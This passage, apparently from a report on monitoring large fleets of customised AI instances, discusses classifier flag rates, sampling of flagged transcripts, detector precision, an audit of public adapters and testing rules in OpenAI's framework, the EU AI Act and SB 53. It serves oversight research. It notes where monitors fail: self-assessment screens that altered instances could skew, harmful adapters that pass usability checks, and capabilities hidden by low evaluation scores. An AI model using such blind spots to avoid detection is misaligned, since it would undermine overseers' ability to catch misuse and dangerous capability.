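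A false-positive rate of 1% still means about 10,000 flags for every million conversations that the stronger classifier passes. According to 凤凰网, the system groups the flags by organisation each night, and accounts with several high-priority flags in a day go to the safety team. This reportedly exposed one customer responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. Grouping works well for finding customers who misuse the service on a large scale, but less well for finding a customer with a single dangerous conversation. The screen would also have nothing to flag in an instance whose user never asks about a hazardous subject, however capable the instance was.

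Self-assessment would have another weakness as a screen for a fleet, because an adapter or memory that changes how an instance treats harmful requests could also change how it judges them. The screen might then fail most often on the instances that had changed most. Full tests of randomly chosen unflagged instances would reveal this if such failures were common enough to appear in the sample.

### What reviewers learn from flagged cases

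A separate review at Anthropic came closer to a two-phase design. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent while the filters were off. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that might have both legitimate and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

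In survey terms, the 62 transcripts had an inclusion probability of one and a design weight of one. Each red-teaming transcript had a 30 in 378 chance of being read, so each one that staff read stands for 12.6. Staff found no clear misuse in those 30, so we can be 95% confident that at most about 35 of the 378 contained any. These readings don't measure how much misuse Sonnet 5 missed among the transcripts it passed. A random sample of those would help only a little at this scale. If staff read 3,000 and found no misuse, the upper limit on the misuse rate would be about one in 1,000, or 133,000 of 133 million chats.

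Flagged cases give a direct estimate of precision. Snowflake, a data-storage company, built a detector for people using AI agents to attack computer systems. *Beyond the Prompt* reports on 610 sessions that the detector flagged in the company's internal data. Reviewers confirmed 21, a precision of 3.4%. They marked another 28 as possible cases or in need of more context, so the figure could be as high as 8%. The other 561 were authorised work, much of it security reviews and troubleshooting that resembled an attack. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but the low precision fits the earlier calculations for rare properties. The detector's sensitivity can't be estimated from flagged sessions alone, because of the verification bias already seen in health surveys.

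### A random sample of public adapters

In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) drew a small probability sample of adapters, the easiest component of an instance to collect, to find out how many public adapters work with the model a user would expect. They searched Hugging Face, a site where people share models, for adapters for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3. They removed duplicates and adapters they had already studied, shuffled the rest and took 40 for each model.

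An adapter passed if its files loaded, it named exactly the right base model, and the overall size of its weight changes exceeded a minimum. Only 6 of the 80 passed.

| Base model | Sampled | Loaded | Wrong base model | Almost no weight change | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 40 | 35 | 15 | 10 | 6 (15%) |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 40 | 27 | 26 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 80 | 62 | 41 | 11 | 6 (7.5%) |

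These checks test whether an adapter is usable, and Aharon and colleagues point out that a harmful adapter could pass them. Many adapters that failed would work well with the older model they were made for. The 7.5% therefore does not estimate how many public adapters are safe or dangerous.

The figure also covers only adapters that the search engine returned, and its ranking favours relevant and popular ones. Within each model's search results, every adapter had the same chance of selection, so the pass rates of 15% for Llama and 0% for Mistral need no weights. Samples of 40 leave wide margins, however. The 95% interval for Llama runs from about 6% to 30%, and the Mistral result is compatible with a true rate as high as 7%. A combined rate must be weighted by the number of adapters in each set of results. If the Mistral searches had returned three times as many adapters as the Llama searches,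 the weighted pass rate would be 3.75%, half the published figure. Repeating the audit on three other base models gave pass rates of 7.5% to 12.5%.

A fleet developer could run both checks on every adapter at almost no cost. In the study, a model with four sound adapters merged into it solved 61.5% of the problems in a mathematics test. Adding an adapter made for the previous version of Llama reduced this to 38.1%, while adding one with almost no weight change changed it by only 0.3 percentage points. A developer who updates the base model but keeps the old adapters could create the same mismatch throughout a fleet. Instances with almost unchanged weights could form their own stratum with a low rate of full tests. The rate should not be zero, because their memory and tools may still differ, and because Paul's experiments showed that harmful training need not produce unusually large weight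 changes.

### Tiered testing and legal requirements

Developers already use cheap tests to decide where to apply expensive ones, but they do this for whole models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) distinguishes scalable evaluations, which are automated tests that approximate a hazardous capability, from deep dives. For scalable evaluations, OpenAI sets a score in advance that would suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. Deep dives collect slower and more expensive evidence, such as expert red teaming, external tests and laboratory studies. An internal safety group reviews the results and can ask for more evidence before it recommends a decision.

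If deep dives go mainly to models with high automated scores, OpenAI will learn little about how often low scores are wrong. AISI's cyber experiments suggest that low scores can be wrong, since some models solved additional tasks only with a much larger token budget. A developer with a few new models a year can guard against this by giving each one a deep dive, but a developer with a million instances has to give deep dives to a random sample.

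Neither this framework nor the European Union's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires developers to test individual personalised instances. OpenAI's framework does call for a new assessment if OpenAI significantly changes how it offers a model, such as by allowing customers to fine-tune it, and the change makes the existing assessment inapplicable. Offering fine-tuning can therefore trigger testing, but the framework treats all the adapters that customers later train as one change.

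The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and carry out adversarial testing. A company that modifies someone else's model can become responsible for this, but the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that this should generally happen only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Training a customer's adapter takes far less. With 10 million tokens and a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, it takes roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ calculations. A third of the computing for a model at the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations is more than 500,000 times as much.

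SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Their developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. The largest developers must also publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and summarise the results of those assessments. The law largely lets developers choose their tests, so a company could include a random survey of its instances in its framework, but it doesn't have to.
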